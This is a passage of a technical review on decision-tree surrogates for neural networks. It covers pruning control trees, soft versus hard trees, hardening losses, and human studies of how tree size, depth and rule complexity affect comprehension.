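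The training method also affects how large a tree needs to be. Li and colleagues tried a method that penalizes each wrong action according to how much it is likely to reduce the reward. On the pole task, a seven-node tree trained this way scored 194.0, outscoring a 63-node tree trained only to copy actions.

### Pruning a large control tree

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) instead trained trees with up to 1,024 leaves to copy control networks, then pruned them. The table shows the average rewards before pruning on six of their ten tasks.

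| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 500 | 488 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
| LunarLanderContinuous (finer engine control) | 262 | 236 |
| HalfCheetah (a running robot) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2D (a walking robot) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

On the two robot tasks at the bottom, even the full trees earned only about half of the network's reward. Ringer and Tokic think the limit of 1,024 leaves was probably too low for these tasks. The CartPole tree grew far more leaves than it needed because the training allowed it to, and pruning eventually reduced it to six without hurting its performance.

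Their most successful pruning method runs the tree, counts the visits to each node and removes a batch of the least visited ones. It then runs the smaller tree and accepts the change only if the reward stays above a minimum. Otherwise, it splits the batch in half and tries each half separately. The reward check is necessary because some rarely visited nodes are crucial, and pruning by visit count alone would remove them.

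On most tasks, the reward declined gradually at first and then fell sharply once the tree became too small. The figures for LunarLanderContinuous are less orderly:

| Leaves | Average reward | Share of the network's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 89.8% |
| 769 | 230.6 | 87.6% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62.1% |
| 116 | 137.9 | 52.4% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78.4% |
| 31 | 168.2 | 63.9% |
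| 29 | 185.3 | 70.4% |

The tree with 32 leaves, about 3% of the original number, earned a higher reward than the one with 126 and passed 200 points, the usual threshold for solving this task. Removing one more leaf lowered its reward by 38 points. But the rewards have standard deviations of 91 to 164 points, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Ringer and Tokic measured reward rather than fidelity. Their LunarLander tree scored 84 points more than the network it approximated. They suggest that the network had overfitted, in which case the tree left out some of the network's faults.

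### Why a deeper tree can be worse

Each leaf of a tree gives the reader a rule, and a tree with high overall accuracy can still contain inaccurate rules. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (Nemecek, Pevny and Marecek, 2024) therefore measures the accuracy of a tree's worst leaf. One CART tree has a leaf that is right only 57.1% of the time on new data. Another tree for the same data has similar overall accuracy, but its worst leaf is right 86.5% of the time.

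Nemecek and colleagues also compared CART trees limited to a depth of 4 with trees that could reach a depth of 20. The worst leaf was more accurate in the shallow trees, by 21 percentage points on datasets with categorical variables and 24 points on purely numerical ones, though this advantage varied widely between datasets. The shallow trees were also 1.6 to 1.7 points more accurate overall when both kinds of tree had a separate XGBoost model in each leaf.

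A deep tree divides the data into small groups, so some leaves base their prediction on only a few examples. The measure is also biased against large trees. Suppose every leaf is right 90% of the time, and five test cases reach each one. A given leaf then has an 8% chance of getting at most three of the five right. With 8 leaves, the chance that at least one does this badly is 49%. With 100 leaves, it is over 99.9%, even though all the leaves are equally accurate.

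These trees learned from the true labels rather than from a network's outputs. For a surrogate tree, the network can label more examples to fill the lower leaves, so extra depth should do less damage. But a deeper tree still has more leaves that could be unreliable.

Nemecek and colleagues developed a method that searches for the tree whose least accurate leaf is as accurate as possible. On average, that leaf was about seven points more accurate than the least accurate leaf in CART trees of the same depth. Their trees did worse at depth 5 than at depth 4, probably because the larger search was too hard to complete in the available time.

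### Better search at the same size

CART and C4.5 are greedy algorithms, which choose the test that helps most right away without considering later tests. Suppose a network approves a loan when exactly one of two conditions, A and B, is true, and each is true for half of the applicants, independently of the other. Neither A nor B alone helps predict the decision. A third condition, C, matches the decision 60% of the time. A greedy algorithm tests C first, and if the tree is limited to two levels, its fidelity stays at 60%. A tree that tests A and then B has 100% fidelity at the same depth.

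An algorithm can avoid this by searching all possible trees, but their number grows exponentially with depth. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPLIT, an algorithm that needs less computation. Greedy choices are most harmful near the root, where they affect everything below. Near the leaves, few tests remain, so the best immediate choice is usually close to the best overall. SPLIT therefore tries all combinations of tests for the first few levels and assumes greedy choices below them. Once it has settled the upper levels, it searches for the best lower ones.

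SPLIT minimizes the error rate plus a penalty for each leaf. On bike rental data, it found good trees in about 10 seconds. GOSDT, the slower search algorithm in Billa and colleagues' benchmark, took about 1,000 seconds to find trees of roughly the same quality. Babbar and colleagues also prove that, for some data, SPLIT is almost always right while a greedy tree of the same maximum depth does little better than guessing.

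The difference is rarely that large on real data. Earlier studies that Babbar and colleagues cite found that the best trees were 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate than greedy ones on average, and up to 10 points more accurate on some datasets.

These figures, too, come from trees trained on the true labels. The same search could use a network's outputs instead, and the gain in fidelity might be larger or smaller. But when the fidelity of greedy trees stops rising at a certain size, the greedy algorithm may be the cause, and a more faithful tree of that size may exist.

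### Training the network to suit a small tree

The methods so far leave the network unchanged. In *Beyond Sparsity* (2018), Wu and colleagues instead trained the network so that a small tree could imitate it. Their method, tree regularization, penalizes networks that need a complicated tree by adding the matching tree's average path length to the training loss.

Calculating the path length requires fitting a tree, which isn't differentiable, so gradient descent can't optimize it directly. Wu and colleagues solved this by training a second network to estimate the path length. Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, found this method slow and hard to tune, and could get satisfactory results from it on only three of their eight datasets.

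Their alternative penalizes the network's weights directly. An L1 penalty pushes most of the weights toward zero, so a unit in the first layer might depend on a single variable, as a test in a standard tree does. A second penalty pushes the weights of different units in different directions, so the units don't all use the same variable. On the three datasets where both methods worked, training with these penalties was 30 to 70 times faster than tree regularization.

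Schaaf and colleagues then looked for the smallest tree whose network still predicted as well as an ordinary one. On hospital readmission data, the tree's fidelity was 92%, compared with 81% for a tree extracted from an ordinary network. The corresponding figures were 94% and 89% on Titanic survival, and 90% and 86% on diabetes among Pima Indians. On an artificial task with a curved boundary, fidelity was slightly lower than for the ordinary network's tree, at 95% compared with 96%. The penalties favor boundaries parallel to the axes, so they suit such a task less well.

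With stronger penalties, the usual relationship between size and fidelity reversed:

| Data | Average path length | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Titanic survival | 7.9 | 91% |
| | 4.7 | 93% |
| | 2.4 | 98% |
| Adult incomes | 39 | 95% |
| | 16 | 98% |
| | 1.7 | 100% |
| Hospital readmissions | 57 | 96% |
| | 16 | 98% |
| | 3.9 | 100% |

The smaller trees match better because each row describes different networks, and strong penalties make a network so simple that a tiny tree can reproduce it. In that case, high fidelity does not show whether the network still performs well.

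The simplest trees could also depend on chance. Schaaf and colleagues trained ten networks with the same settings but different random starting weights, and extracted a tree from each. On the Titanic data, all ten trees agreed on only 70% of test passengers when their average path length was 2.4, but on every passenger when it was 4.7.

The clearest example of a tree that is too small comes from data on poisonous and edible mushrooms. One tree tested only whether the mushroom had no odor, so its average path length was 1. Another had an average path length of 6.1 and showed which combinations of features led to each prediction. Schaaf and colleagues conclude that the first tree is of little use for understanding the network as a whole.

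That conclusion depends on which features the network uses. If it uses only odor, the one-test tree explains it completely and shows the reader that the network is crude. If it also uses other features, the tree leaves them out. The tree's path length is 1 in both cases, so only its fidelity could help distinguish them, and Schaaf and colleagues don't report fidelity for these two trees.

### Size as a stand-in for understanding

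Most of these experiments are based on the assumption that a smaller tree is easier to understand, but do not test it with people. Craven states this assumption openly and adds that it holds only "other things being equal." Ringer and Tokic concede that people might find a large tree with clear variables more readable than a small one with obscure variables. Like Schaaf and colleagues, they leave human studies to future work.

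A physician examined Bastani and colleagues' diabetes tree, which has a branch for patients over 50 with high cholesterol. In this branch, a diagnosis such as a fungal nail infection or abdominal pain lowered the predicted risk. The physician knew of no medical reason for this but suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor and received advice. The pattern applied only to this group, so a tree that stopped after testing age and cholesterol would have missed it.

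Bastani and colleagues also tested 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning on two explanations of the diabetes forest, a tree with 31 nodes and a much shorter list of "if, else if" rules. The students answered more accurately with the tree. When asked which part of the explanation mattered for a certain group of patients, 91% answered correctly with the tree, compared with 65% with the list. The tree was easier to use despite being larger because a reader can follow one branch and ignore the rest.

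This experiment compared a tree with a list rather than trees of different sizes, so it can't show how many tests are too many. It measured how well the students understood the surrogates, so Bastani and colleagues also checked four of the five correct answers against the forest. All four of the answers from the tree were true of the forest, but only three of those from the list were.

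## Measured fidelity of soft trees and the cost of making them hard

A soft tree can match a network more closely near a single input than a standard tree does. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, March 2026) makes the most direct comparison, testing three kinds of surrogate inside LIME. But soft trees are harder to read, so researchers often turn them into hard trees after training. This step, called hardening, can ruin a tree that worked well.

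### Soft trees inside LIME

The networks had four hidden layers and were trained on eight tabular datasets. The surrogate for each prediction was a linear model, a standard tree or a soft tree. To build each soft tree, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos started with a standard tree, replaced its sharp thresholds with smooth curves, then adjusted all the tests and leaves together by gradient descent. They define each soft test on one variable, as in a standard tree.

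The table shows the R² between each surrogate and the network on the generated inputs.

| Data | Variables | Linear model | Standard tree | Soft tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 30 | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Iris flowers | 4 | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 |
| Wine | 13 | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
| Digits | 64 | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Forest cover | 54 | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 |
| California Housing | 8 | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
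| Diabetes | 10 | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames Housing | 80 | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

The soft tree beat the standard tree on all eight datasets, by 0.07 to 0.36. The gain could come from the soft routing, from adjusting all the tests together, or from both. Softening alone was not enough in a trial on two of the wine variables, where the softened tree matched the model badly until gradient descent readjusted it.

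The linear model performed best on Ames Housing and close to best on Diabetes, while the standard tree performed worst on both. On these datasets, the network's output probably changes at a fairly steady rate near a typical input. A linear model can represent that with one weight per variable, but a standard tree has to approximate it with a series of constant steps.

Changing how LIME draws its variations can also raise these scores, even with a linear surrogate. GLIME, a version of LIME that does this, scored 0.913 on Ames Housing and 0.825 on breast cancer, higher than the soft tree on both, but only 0.465 on California Housing. GLIME changes the neighborhood, so its scores may not be fully comparable, but they suggest that poor sampling causes some of the linear model's low fidelity.

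Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also varied the number of hidden layers in the network. With three or more, the linear surrogate's R² often fell below 0.2. The standard tree's fidelity leveled off or dropped after two or three layers, and the soft tree's held up best.

The soft tree's explanations were less repeatable, however. LIME varies the input at random, so explaining the same prediction twice can give different results. To measure repeatability, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos turned each surrogate into a list of variable importances and calculated the cosine similarity between lists from repeated runs. A score of 1 means that the importances always have the same proportions. On Digits, the linear model scored 0.980 (an angle of about 11° between lists), the standard tree 0.961 and the soft tree 0.816 (about 35°). On the other seven datasets, the soft tree scored at least 0.931.

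They argue that lower stability is not a weakness, because varied explanations raise the chance of finding the most faithful one. That may help a researcher who compares the results of many runs, but not a refused loan applicant who gets one explanation and could as easily have gotten another.

Soft routing might make explanations change gradually from one input to the next. The paper proves this for a fixed soft tree, but the proof doesn't cover LIME, which trains a new surrogate for every input. In the experiments, the soft tree gave neighboring inputs the most similar explanations on four datasets and the least similar on three.

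Bouyahia and Kalogeratos say that soft trees remain interpretable because a person can trace a path from the root to a leaf. They did not test this with people, and a soft tree's prediction does not depend on a single path. Their stability scores use only the lists of importances, not the paths. For California Housing, such a list has eight numbers whichever surrogate produced it. If the surrogate is a linear model, these numbers are its weights, and a reader needs only them and a constant to calculate its output. The reader can't calculate a soft tree's output from its list, because the list omits the thresholds and leaves.

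### Soft and standard copies of a controller

Soft trees have no consistent advantage at imitating a network across all its inputs. Dahlin and colleagues trained standard and soft trees to copy networks that control simple machines. One network has 38,531 weights and plays CartPole, a pole-balancing task. Its inputs are the position and speed of the cart and the angle and speed of the pole, and it pushes the cart left or right. Each step earns one point, up to 200.

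Dahlin and colleagues recorded about 148,000 of the network's decisions and trained trees of depth 2 to 9 on them. They compared the trees with the network on a grid of 10,000 situations. The standard trees' agreement with the network hardly changed with depth, while the soft trees' agreement changed more and was highest at depth 9.

Every standard tree except the depth-3 tree earned the full reward of 200 points. Soft trees of depth 2 to 5 and of depth 7 matched the network's reward within the margin of error, but the depth-9 soft tree, which had the best agreement, did not. Dahlin and colleagues point out that many situations on the grid may seldom occur in play, so agreement there need not affect the reward.

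The smallest standard tree to average 200 points needed six numbers: a variable and a threshold for each of three tests. The smallest soft tree to do so needed 52, including 16 action probabilities in its leaves.

The soft tree did better on size in a task with two variables, driving an underpowered car up a hill. Soft trees agreed best with the network at depth 5, and deeper ones seemed to overfit. Standard trees kept improving up to depth 9 and matched the network's reward from depth 7. The tests in the depth-5 soft tree contain 93 numbers, while those in a full standard tree of depth 7 contain 254. (The paper gives 330 for its depth-7 tree, which is more than its own counting rule allows.)

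A third task, driving a car around a track, used images of 96 × 96 pixels. The soft trees failed to complete the task, while standard trees of depth 16 or more drove each single track as well as the network. A weighted test on these images has 9,217 parameters, and each track supplied only 2,310 to 3,320 images. The standard trees may have partly memorized the route, since the car always started from the same place.

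### Two ways to harden a soft tree

Researchers harden soft trees in two main ways:

- They send each input to its most probable leaf and use only that leaf's prediction. The tests are still weighted sums.
- They also reduce each test to one variable, which produces a standard tree.

Silva and colleagues simplify the test at each node by keeping only the variable with the largest weight and dividing the threshold by that weight. They then replace the smooth curve with a yes-or-no answer and keep only the most probable action at each leaf.

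A real example shows how much this can change. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, print a soft tree for CartPole. Its root calculates this sum and turns it into a probability:

−1.14 × cart position − 0.30 × cart speed + 0.94 × pole angle + 0.11 × pole speed + 0.99

Keeping only the weight furthest from zero reduces this node to a test of whether the cart's position is below 0.87. The test no longer uses the angle of the pole that the tree is supposed to balance.

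The formula that Silva and colleagues print selects the largest weight instead of the one furthest from zero, so it would keep the pole's angle. The test would then be whether the angle is above −1.05 radians (about −60°), which would always be true because a game ends when the pole tilts by more than 12°.

Hardening a node changes fewer decisions when one weight is much larger than the rest. Suppose a node sends loan applicants right if debt + 0.9 × missed payments is above 0.6, and both variables are spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1. The hardened node tests only whether debt is above 0.6, which sends 40% of applicants the other way. If the weight on missed payments were 0.1, only 5% would go the other way.

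Much of the 40% disagreement comes from keeping the old threshold of 0.6. Missed payments added 0.45 to the sum on average, so that threshold is too high once they are removed. With a threshold of 0.15, the hardened test would disagree with the original for 17.5% of applicants.

### Why a better soft tree can harden into a worse one

Hardening a soft tree is risky even when its weighted sums are kept. In *From Soft Trees to Hard Trees*, Zeng, Yao and colleagues (2021) sent each input to its most probable leaf without changing the tests, and found that a soft tree with a lower error can harden into a tree with a higher one.

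For example, suppose a network outputs 0.4 for one input and 0.6 for another. Two soft trees, each with one test and two leaves, imitate it.

| | Values in the leaves | Probability of going right | Soft outputs | Hardened outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree A | 0 and 1 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0 and 1 |
| Tree B | 0.35 and 0.65 | nearly 0 and nearly 1 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.35 and 0.65 |

Tree A has no error while it is soft, but hardening it makes both outputs wrong by 0.4. Tree B is wrong by 0.05 before and after hardening. A method that chooses the tree with the lower soft error picks tree A.

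If the surrogate only has to determine whether the output is above 0.5, both trees are right before and after hardening. This fits Zeng and colleagues' observation that hardening usually works well for classification but often fails when the output is a number. Frosst and Hinton, for instance, lost only a little accuracy by using the most probable leaf. A surrogate that has to reproduce a network's probabilities is closer to the numerical case, so hardening could preserve its labels but distort its probabilities.

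Zeng and colleagues trained a soft tree on a four-step staircase function, which a hard tree of depth 2 can reproduce exactly. The soft tree's error generally fell during 50,000 rounds of training. The hardened tree's error rose at around 20,000 rounds and dropped sharply at around 30,000, so the soft error was a poor guide to when to stop training. Training produced the best tree only when the tests started close to the right positions.

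Zeng and colleagues reduced the gap between the soft and hard trees by making the soft tests steeper. They raised β, the same factor as in Frosst and Hinton's formula, from 1 to 3 and 5, but this made training harder. For an input whose weighted sum is 1, raising β from 1 to 5 reduces the test's slope from 0.20 to 0.03, so training on that input changes the test much less, even if the input is on the wrong side.

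They also tried Frosst and Hinton's balance penalty, which gave good soft trees but much worse hard ones. Another method, One-Stage Tree, produced soft and hard trees that performed alike, but both performed badly. All of these experiments used artificial data with one input variable, so the drop in performance from soft to hard trees could be larger or smaller on real data.

### Hardened controllers

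Silva and colleagues tested hardening on four control tasks. They trained their soft trees on the tasks themselves, not on a network's outputs, so the table shows rewards rather than fidelity. The last column gives the rewards of standard trees trained to copy the decisions of the best model on each task.

| Task | Network | Soft tree | Hardened tree | Copied standard tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
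| CartPole (maximum 500) | 500 | 500 | 499.5 | 66.3 |
| Lunar Lander | 87.7 | 97.9 | −88 | −280.9 |
| Tracking wildfires | −86.7 | −32.0 | −36.4 | −67.9 |
| StarCraft II mini-game | 6.6 | 6.6 | 4.2 | −3.0 |

Hardening the soft trees barely reduced performance on CartPole, but on the lander task it made a good policy bad. Even so, the hardened trees performed better than the copied trees on every task.

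Marton and colleagues reached the opposite ranking when they repeated the comparison. They also introduced SYMPOL, a method that trains a standard tree directly.

| Task | Network | Soft tree | Hardened tree | Copied tree, depth 5 | Copied tree, depth 8 | SYMPOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (maximum 500) | 500 | 500 | 128 | 446 | 476 | 500 |
| Swinging up a jointed arm | −72 | −77 | −205 | −97 | −75 | −80 |
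| Lunar Lander | 241 | −124 | −221 | −197 | −150 | −57 |
| Driving up a hill | 95 | −4 | −10 | 97 | 96 | 94 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | −191 | −310 | −1,343 | −1,251 | −854 | −323 |

On CartPole, hardening reduced the soft tree's reward from 500 to 128, and to 11 when Marton and colleagues used a different training algorithm. The trees that copied a network lost far less, scoring 446 and 476, compared with 66.3 for the copied tree in Silva and colleagues' experiment.

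The size of the soft trees probably explains part of the disagreement. Silva and colleagues report that their best soft tree for CartPole had only two leaves, although the hardened tree they print is larger. Marton and colleagues chose the settings that gave the soft tree the highest reward, without checking how well it would harden, and got a tree of depth 7. If each hardened test has a 95% chance of sending an input the same way as before, and the tests are independent, the input has only a 70% chance of following the same path through all seven.

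The two teams also selected and trained their trees differently. Silva and colleagues searched over many sizes and hardened the best-performing models, while Marton and colleagues averaged over five training runs with fixed settings. They also replaced the smooth curve σ with one that can reach exactly 0 or 1, which they expected to help. Neither paper shows which difference mattered most.

The hardened trees were also very small, because many of their tests were redundant. A full tree of depth 7 has 255 nodes, but on CartPole an average of only 14 remained after Marton and colleagues removed tests whose answers were already certain. The trees that copied the network had 62 and 315 nodes. A complexity penalty would favor the hardened trees, even though they played much worse.

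These losses don't necessarily contradict Zeng and colleagues' observation, even though choosing between two actions is a kind of classification. Zeng and colleagues kept all the variables in each test when they hardened their trees, whereas the hardening here drops all but one. In a control task, one mistake can also lead to others.

SYMPOL avoids hardening by using yes-or-no tests for every decision and treating them as smooth only when calculating how to adjust them. On CartPole, its trees scored the full 500 points with an average of 39 nodes. On Lunar Lander, SYMPOL did better than the other trees but scored 298 points less than the network. A SYMPOL tree learns the task on its own, so it can replace a network but doesn't explain one.

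### Weighted tests with fewer variables

A hard test can also use a weighted sum of only some of the variables. In *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán built a tree with such tests to explain a network that sorts small pictures of clothing into ten types. The network's early layers turn each picture into 400 features. The tree imitates only the last layers, which use 59,134 weights to choose a type from those features.

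Their algorithm improves one test at a time while keeping the rest of the tree fixed. For each training picture that reaches the test, it checks which branch leads to the better prediction. It then looks for a weighted sum that sends as many pictures as possible to their better branch, with an L1 penalty that removes variables from the sum. The routing is hard throughout, so the tree doesn't need to be hardened afterward.

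| Tree | Test error | Nodes | Variables per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted tests | 11.7% | 23 | 32 to 219 |
| Standard tree, same algorithm | 21.8% | 4,400 | 1 |
| Standard tree, CART | 23.4% | 5,567 | 1 |

The tree with weighted tests had an error rate only about one percentage point higher than the network's. Given these error rates, the tree's fidelity could be anywhere from about 78% to 99%. But the standard trees made about twice as many errors with roughly 200 times as many nodes, so the weighted sums were clearly worthwhile for this network.

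The explanations are still long. A picture goes through only three or four tests, but those tests contain between 314 and 604 weights. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán report that stronger penalties can reduce the weights in the whole tree from about 5,000 to 220 with broadly similar error.

A reader also has to work out what the 400 features mean, the problem Frosst and Hinton wanted to avoid by testing pixels directly. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán partly solve it by showing which area of the picture each test depends on. The test that separates bags from sneakers relies mainly on the top left, where a bag has a corner and a shoe has a gap. They found an oddly shaped bag that the network and the tree both misclassified as a shoe. After they drew in the missing corner, both classified it correctly.

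### Several thresholds on one variable

Another design, from *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (Upadhya and Cohen, 2025), keeps one variable per test but allows several thresholds. For example, a single test could send applicants under 25 and over 65 to the left and everyone else to the right. A standard tree needs two tests for that.

To find such a test, their algorithm grows a small standard tree on one variable, which divides that variable's values into ranges. It then assigns each range to one of the two branches so that the examples in each branch have labels as similar as possible. It does this for every variable and keeps the best result. A reader can view the test as a graph of one variable, colored to show which values go left.

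Upadhya and Cohen trained their trees on true labels, so the table shows average accuracy on 26 datasets, not fidelity. DPDT builds standard trees but chooses their tests less greedily than CART does. The refined trees had another round of training, which readjusted each test in turn.

| Trees | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, CART | 83.9% | 82.3% | 85.1% |
| Standard, DPDT | 84.9% | 83.8% | 86.2% |
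| Several thresholds | 84.5% | 83.7% | 86.2% |
| Several thresholds, refined | 85.0% | 84.6% | 86.8% |
| Several thresholds, three branches, refined | 86.4% | 86.2% | 88.0% |

Every method scored lower at depth 4 than at depth 2, which is unusual, so it is safer to compare trees of the same depth. At each depth, trees with extra thresholds scored about one percentage point higher than CART, but DPDT did at least as well with ordinary tests. After refinement, the trees with extra thresholds beat DPDT by less than a point. Trees with three branches per test scored higher still, but at depth 6 they can have 729 leaves, compared with 64 for trees with two.

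The benefit can be much larger on particular data. Upadhya and Cohen prove that there is no limit to how many tests one test of this kind can save, because a variable's ranges can alternate between two classes any number of times. In a tree they trained on eye-movement data, each of three tests would take at least three more tests in a standard tree.

A test that divides a variable into five ranges still has four thresholds. A person following a path meets fewer tests and fewer repeated variables but has to spend longer on each test. Upadhya and Cohen acknowledge that these tests may be harder to understand than ordinary ones, and they leave to future studies with people whether the shorter path makes up for this.

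## Experiments with people on size, depth and number of variables

People take longer to answer questions about larger trees and rule sets. The extra time depends mainly on how much of the model they have to read for a particular answer, so a tree with many leaves can still be quick to use. Experiments also show that people who can predict a model's output don't necessarily make better decisions with its help.

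### Tables, trees and rules

In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) compared four ways of presenting a classifier: decision tables, binary trees, if-then rules and rules with weighted sums. A decision table lists combinations of conditions in a grid, with the prediction for each. Business students who had never used any of these formats classified cases, checked whether a classifier agreed with a statement, and judged whether two classifiers were equivalent.

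The students were significantly faster, more accurate and more confident with tables than with the other formats, and voted tables the easiest to use. A table and a tree can contain the same rules, so the number of rules does not fully determine how easy a model is to use.

According to Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, larger classifiers made students' answers slower, less accurate and less confident. The students also had much more trouble with logical questions, such as whether a classifier was consistent with a statement, than with classifying a case.

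### Following one path and judging the whole tree

*What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) reports the most detailed experiment on the shape of trees. The 69 respondents were researchers, staff and students in computing from Slovenia and Croatia; 52 answered all 98 questions, and 17 did only the first task. The trees sorted animals into seven classes, such as mammals and insects, by features such as feathers, milk and the number of legs. They had 3 to 11 leaves, and their tests had two to four possible outcomes.

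Four of the tasks had right and wrong answers:

| Task | What respondents did | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Found the class of an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Explain | Said which features would have to change, or stay the same, to put the animal in another class | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Validate | Checked whether the tree agreed with a statement | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Discover | Found the unusual feature of some animals in a class, such as birds that can't fly | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

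In two further tasks, respondents rated 11 trees on a five-level scale and compared pairs of trees side by side.

Response times depended most on what Piltaver and colleagues call question depth, the depth of the deepest leaf that a person needs to reach to answer the question. To isolate its effect, they compared questions that differed by one step in depth, with the number of leaves and outcomes per test held constant. In the classification task, the deeper question took significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons, and respondents found it significantly harder in 16.

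Extra leaves also slowed people down, but not when the answer was close to the root. The number of leaves mattered more in the "validate" and "discover" tasks, which require searching a larger part of the tree.

The ratings of whole trees followed a different pattern. The table shows the correlation between each of four measures of size and the average difficulty ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ratings rise in a straight line with the measure.

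| Measure | Correlation with rated difficulty |
|---|---|
| Leaves | 0.97 |
| Nodes | 0.88 |
| Depth | 0.57 |
| Outcomes per test | 0.17 |

In a separate comparison, respondents saw two trees with nine leaves each, one of depth 2 and the other of depth 4. Their average preference was only 0.15 on a scale from −3 to 3. About a third saw no difference, while 29% saw more than a slight difference but were split about evenly over which tree was better.

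Question depth is the length of the path to one answer, while tree depth is the length of the longest path in the tree. This difference may explain why question depth had the largest effect on response times but tree depth had hardly any effect in this comparison. Both nine-leaf trees contain four tests with three outcomes each. In the shallow tree, every leaf is reached after two tests. The deep tree arranges its tests in a chain, so its leaves are reached after one to four tests.

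People should therefore find the deep tree's first leaves faster than they find leaves in the shallow tree, and its last leaves more slowly. Judging either tree as a whole requires taking in four tests and nine leaves, which may be why the respondents had no clear preference.

Tree depth still correlated somewhat with the ratings across all 11 trees (0.57) because deeper trees usually have more leaves. With so few trees, this correlation is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.87, whereas the interval for the correlation between the number of leaves and the ratings runs from 0.89 to 0.99.

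Piltaver and colleagues also propose a measure that combines the whole tree with its individual paths. For each leaf, they add up the number of outcomes of every test on the path. They then average these sums over the leaves, weighting each by the share of cases that reach the leaf. In a tree with two outcomes per test, the result is twice the average path length, the measure that Zhang and Gionis prefer. The new measure's correlation with the ratings was 0.94, nearly as strong as that of the number of leaves, so 11 trees are too few to show which measure is better.

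None of the changes in size had a statistically significant effect on the share of correct answers, but nearly every answer in the classification task was right, which left little room for an effect there. Experience made a clearer difference. Data-mining experts answered 96% of the "explain" questions correctly and students 83%. In the "discover" task, the figures were 89% and 64%. A tree that is easy for the researcher who built it may therefore be too hard for its intended users.

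Presentation mattered about as much as size. On the scale from −3 to 3, respondents preferred a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10 by 1.92 points. They preferred a diagram to the same tree in indented text by 2.31 points, and meaningful names to meaningless ones by 1.54. Statements containing a "not" were harder to check than positive ones, and this difference was larger than the effect of any change in the tree's size.

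### Extra lines and new concepts

A rule set is a list of if-then rules in which the reader looks for the one that applies. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested which kinds of complexity make such a list slow to use. The researchers recruited 900 people online and analyzed the answers of 367. Most of the others had failed the practice questions, so the results describe people who could already use the rules.

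The rules recommended meals or medicines to imaginary aliens. For example, a rule might recommend vegetables if the weather is sunny and the alien is calm. Lage and colleagues chose aliens so that nobody could guess the answers from experience. They wrote the rules by hand to resemble those that an algorithm would learn.

For each question, participants predicted a recommendation, checked a given one, or worked out whether a change in the alien's situation would affect whether a recommendation was right. The table shows how much each kind of complexity added to the time participants took to answer correctly.

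| Change to the rules | Medicines | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 s | 1.0 s |
| One more item in each line's recommendation | 2.4 s | 1.6 s |
| One more concept | 6.0 s | 5.9 s |
| Defining the concepts separately instead of writing them out in each line | 13.0 s | 7.9 s |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 1.9 s | 0.9 s |

A concept here is a combination of conditions that appears in several rules, such as "rainy or windy". The designer can write it out each time, or define it once as "bad weather" and use the name. Lage and colleagues expected names to help, but the names slowed people down. One possible reason is that a reader has to find the definition and then return to the rule, instead of reading one long line.

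Concepts had statistically significant effects in both settings. Extra lines had a significant effect only for medicines, judging by the p-values in the paper's table, but the paper's text reports the significant effect for meals.

Lage and colleagues designed the questions so that participants had to work out every concept to get the answer but could skip most of the lines, so we can't simply conclude that one concept is as hard as six lines. Question depth and the number of leaves differed in a similar way in Piltaver and colleagues' trees. In both experiments, the parts of a model that people had to use took them more time than the parts they could ignore.

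Repeating conditions had no significant effect, but it could still slow people down: the 95% confidence interval for medicines runs from about one second faster to about five seconds slower per repetition. The experiment also repeated conditions only across different lines, so it did not cover trees that test the same variable twice on one path.

The experiment tested up to ten lines and five concepts. Going from two lines to ten added about 8 to 9 seconds to answer times, and going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds. Five concepts is below Miller's memory limit of seven items, so the results can't show whether answers become much slower beyond that limit.

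None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to prioritize accuracy over speed, and think this led them to respond more slowly when a task was harder instead of making more mistakes. Accuracy was much lower in an earlier trial with time limits. A bank employee with customers waiting might therefore make mistakes where these participants took longer.

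The kind of question affected accuracy much more than the size of the rule set. In the experiments on size, people's odds of correctly answering a question about a changed situation were about a quarter of their odds for a simple prediction when the rules were about medicines, and about a fifth when they were about meals. This is a problem for refused loan applicants, who often want to know what would have happened if their debts had been lower.

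### Predicting a model and making good use of it

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) studied the effects of the number of variables in a model and of showing people its weights. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two variables, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some participants saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and others saw only its predictions.

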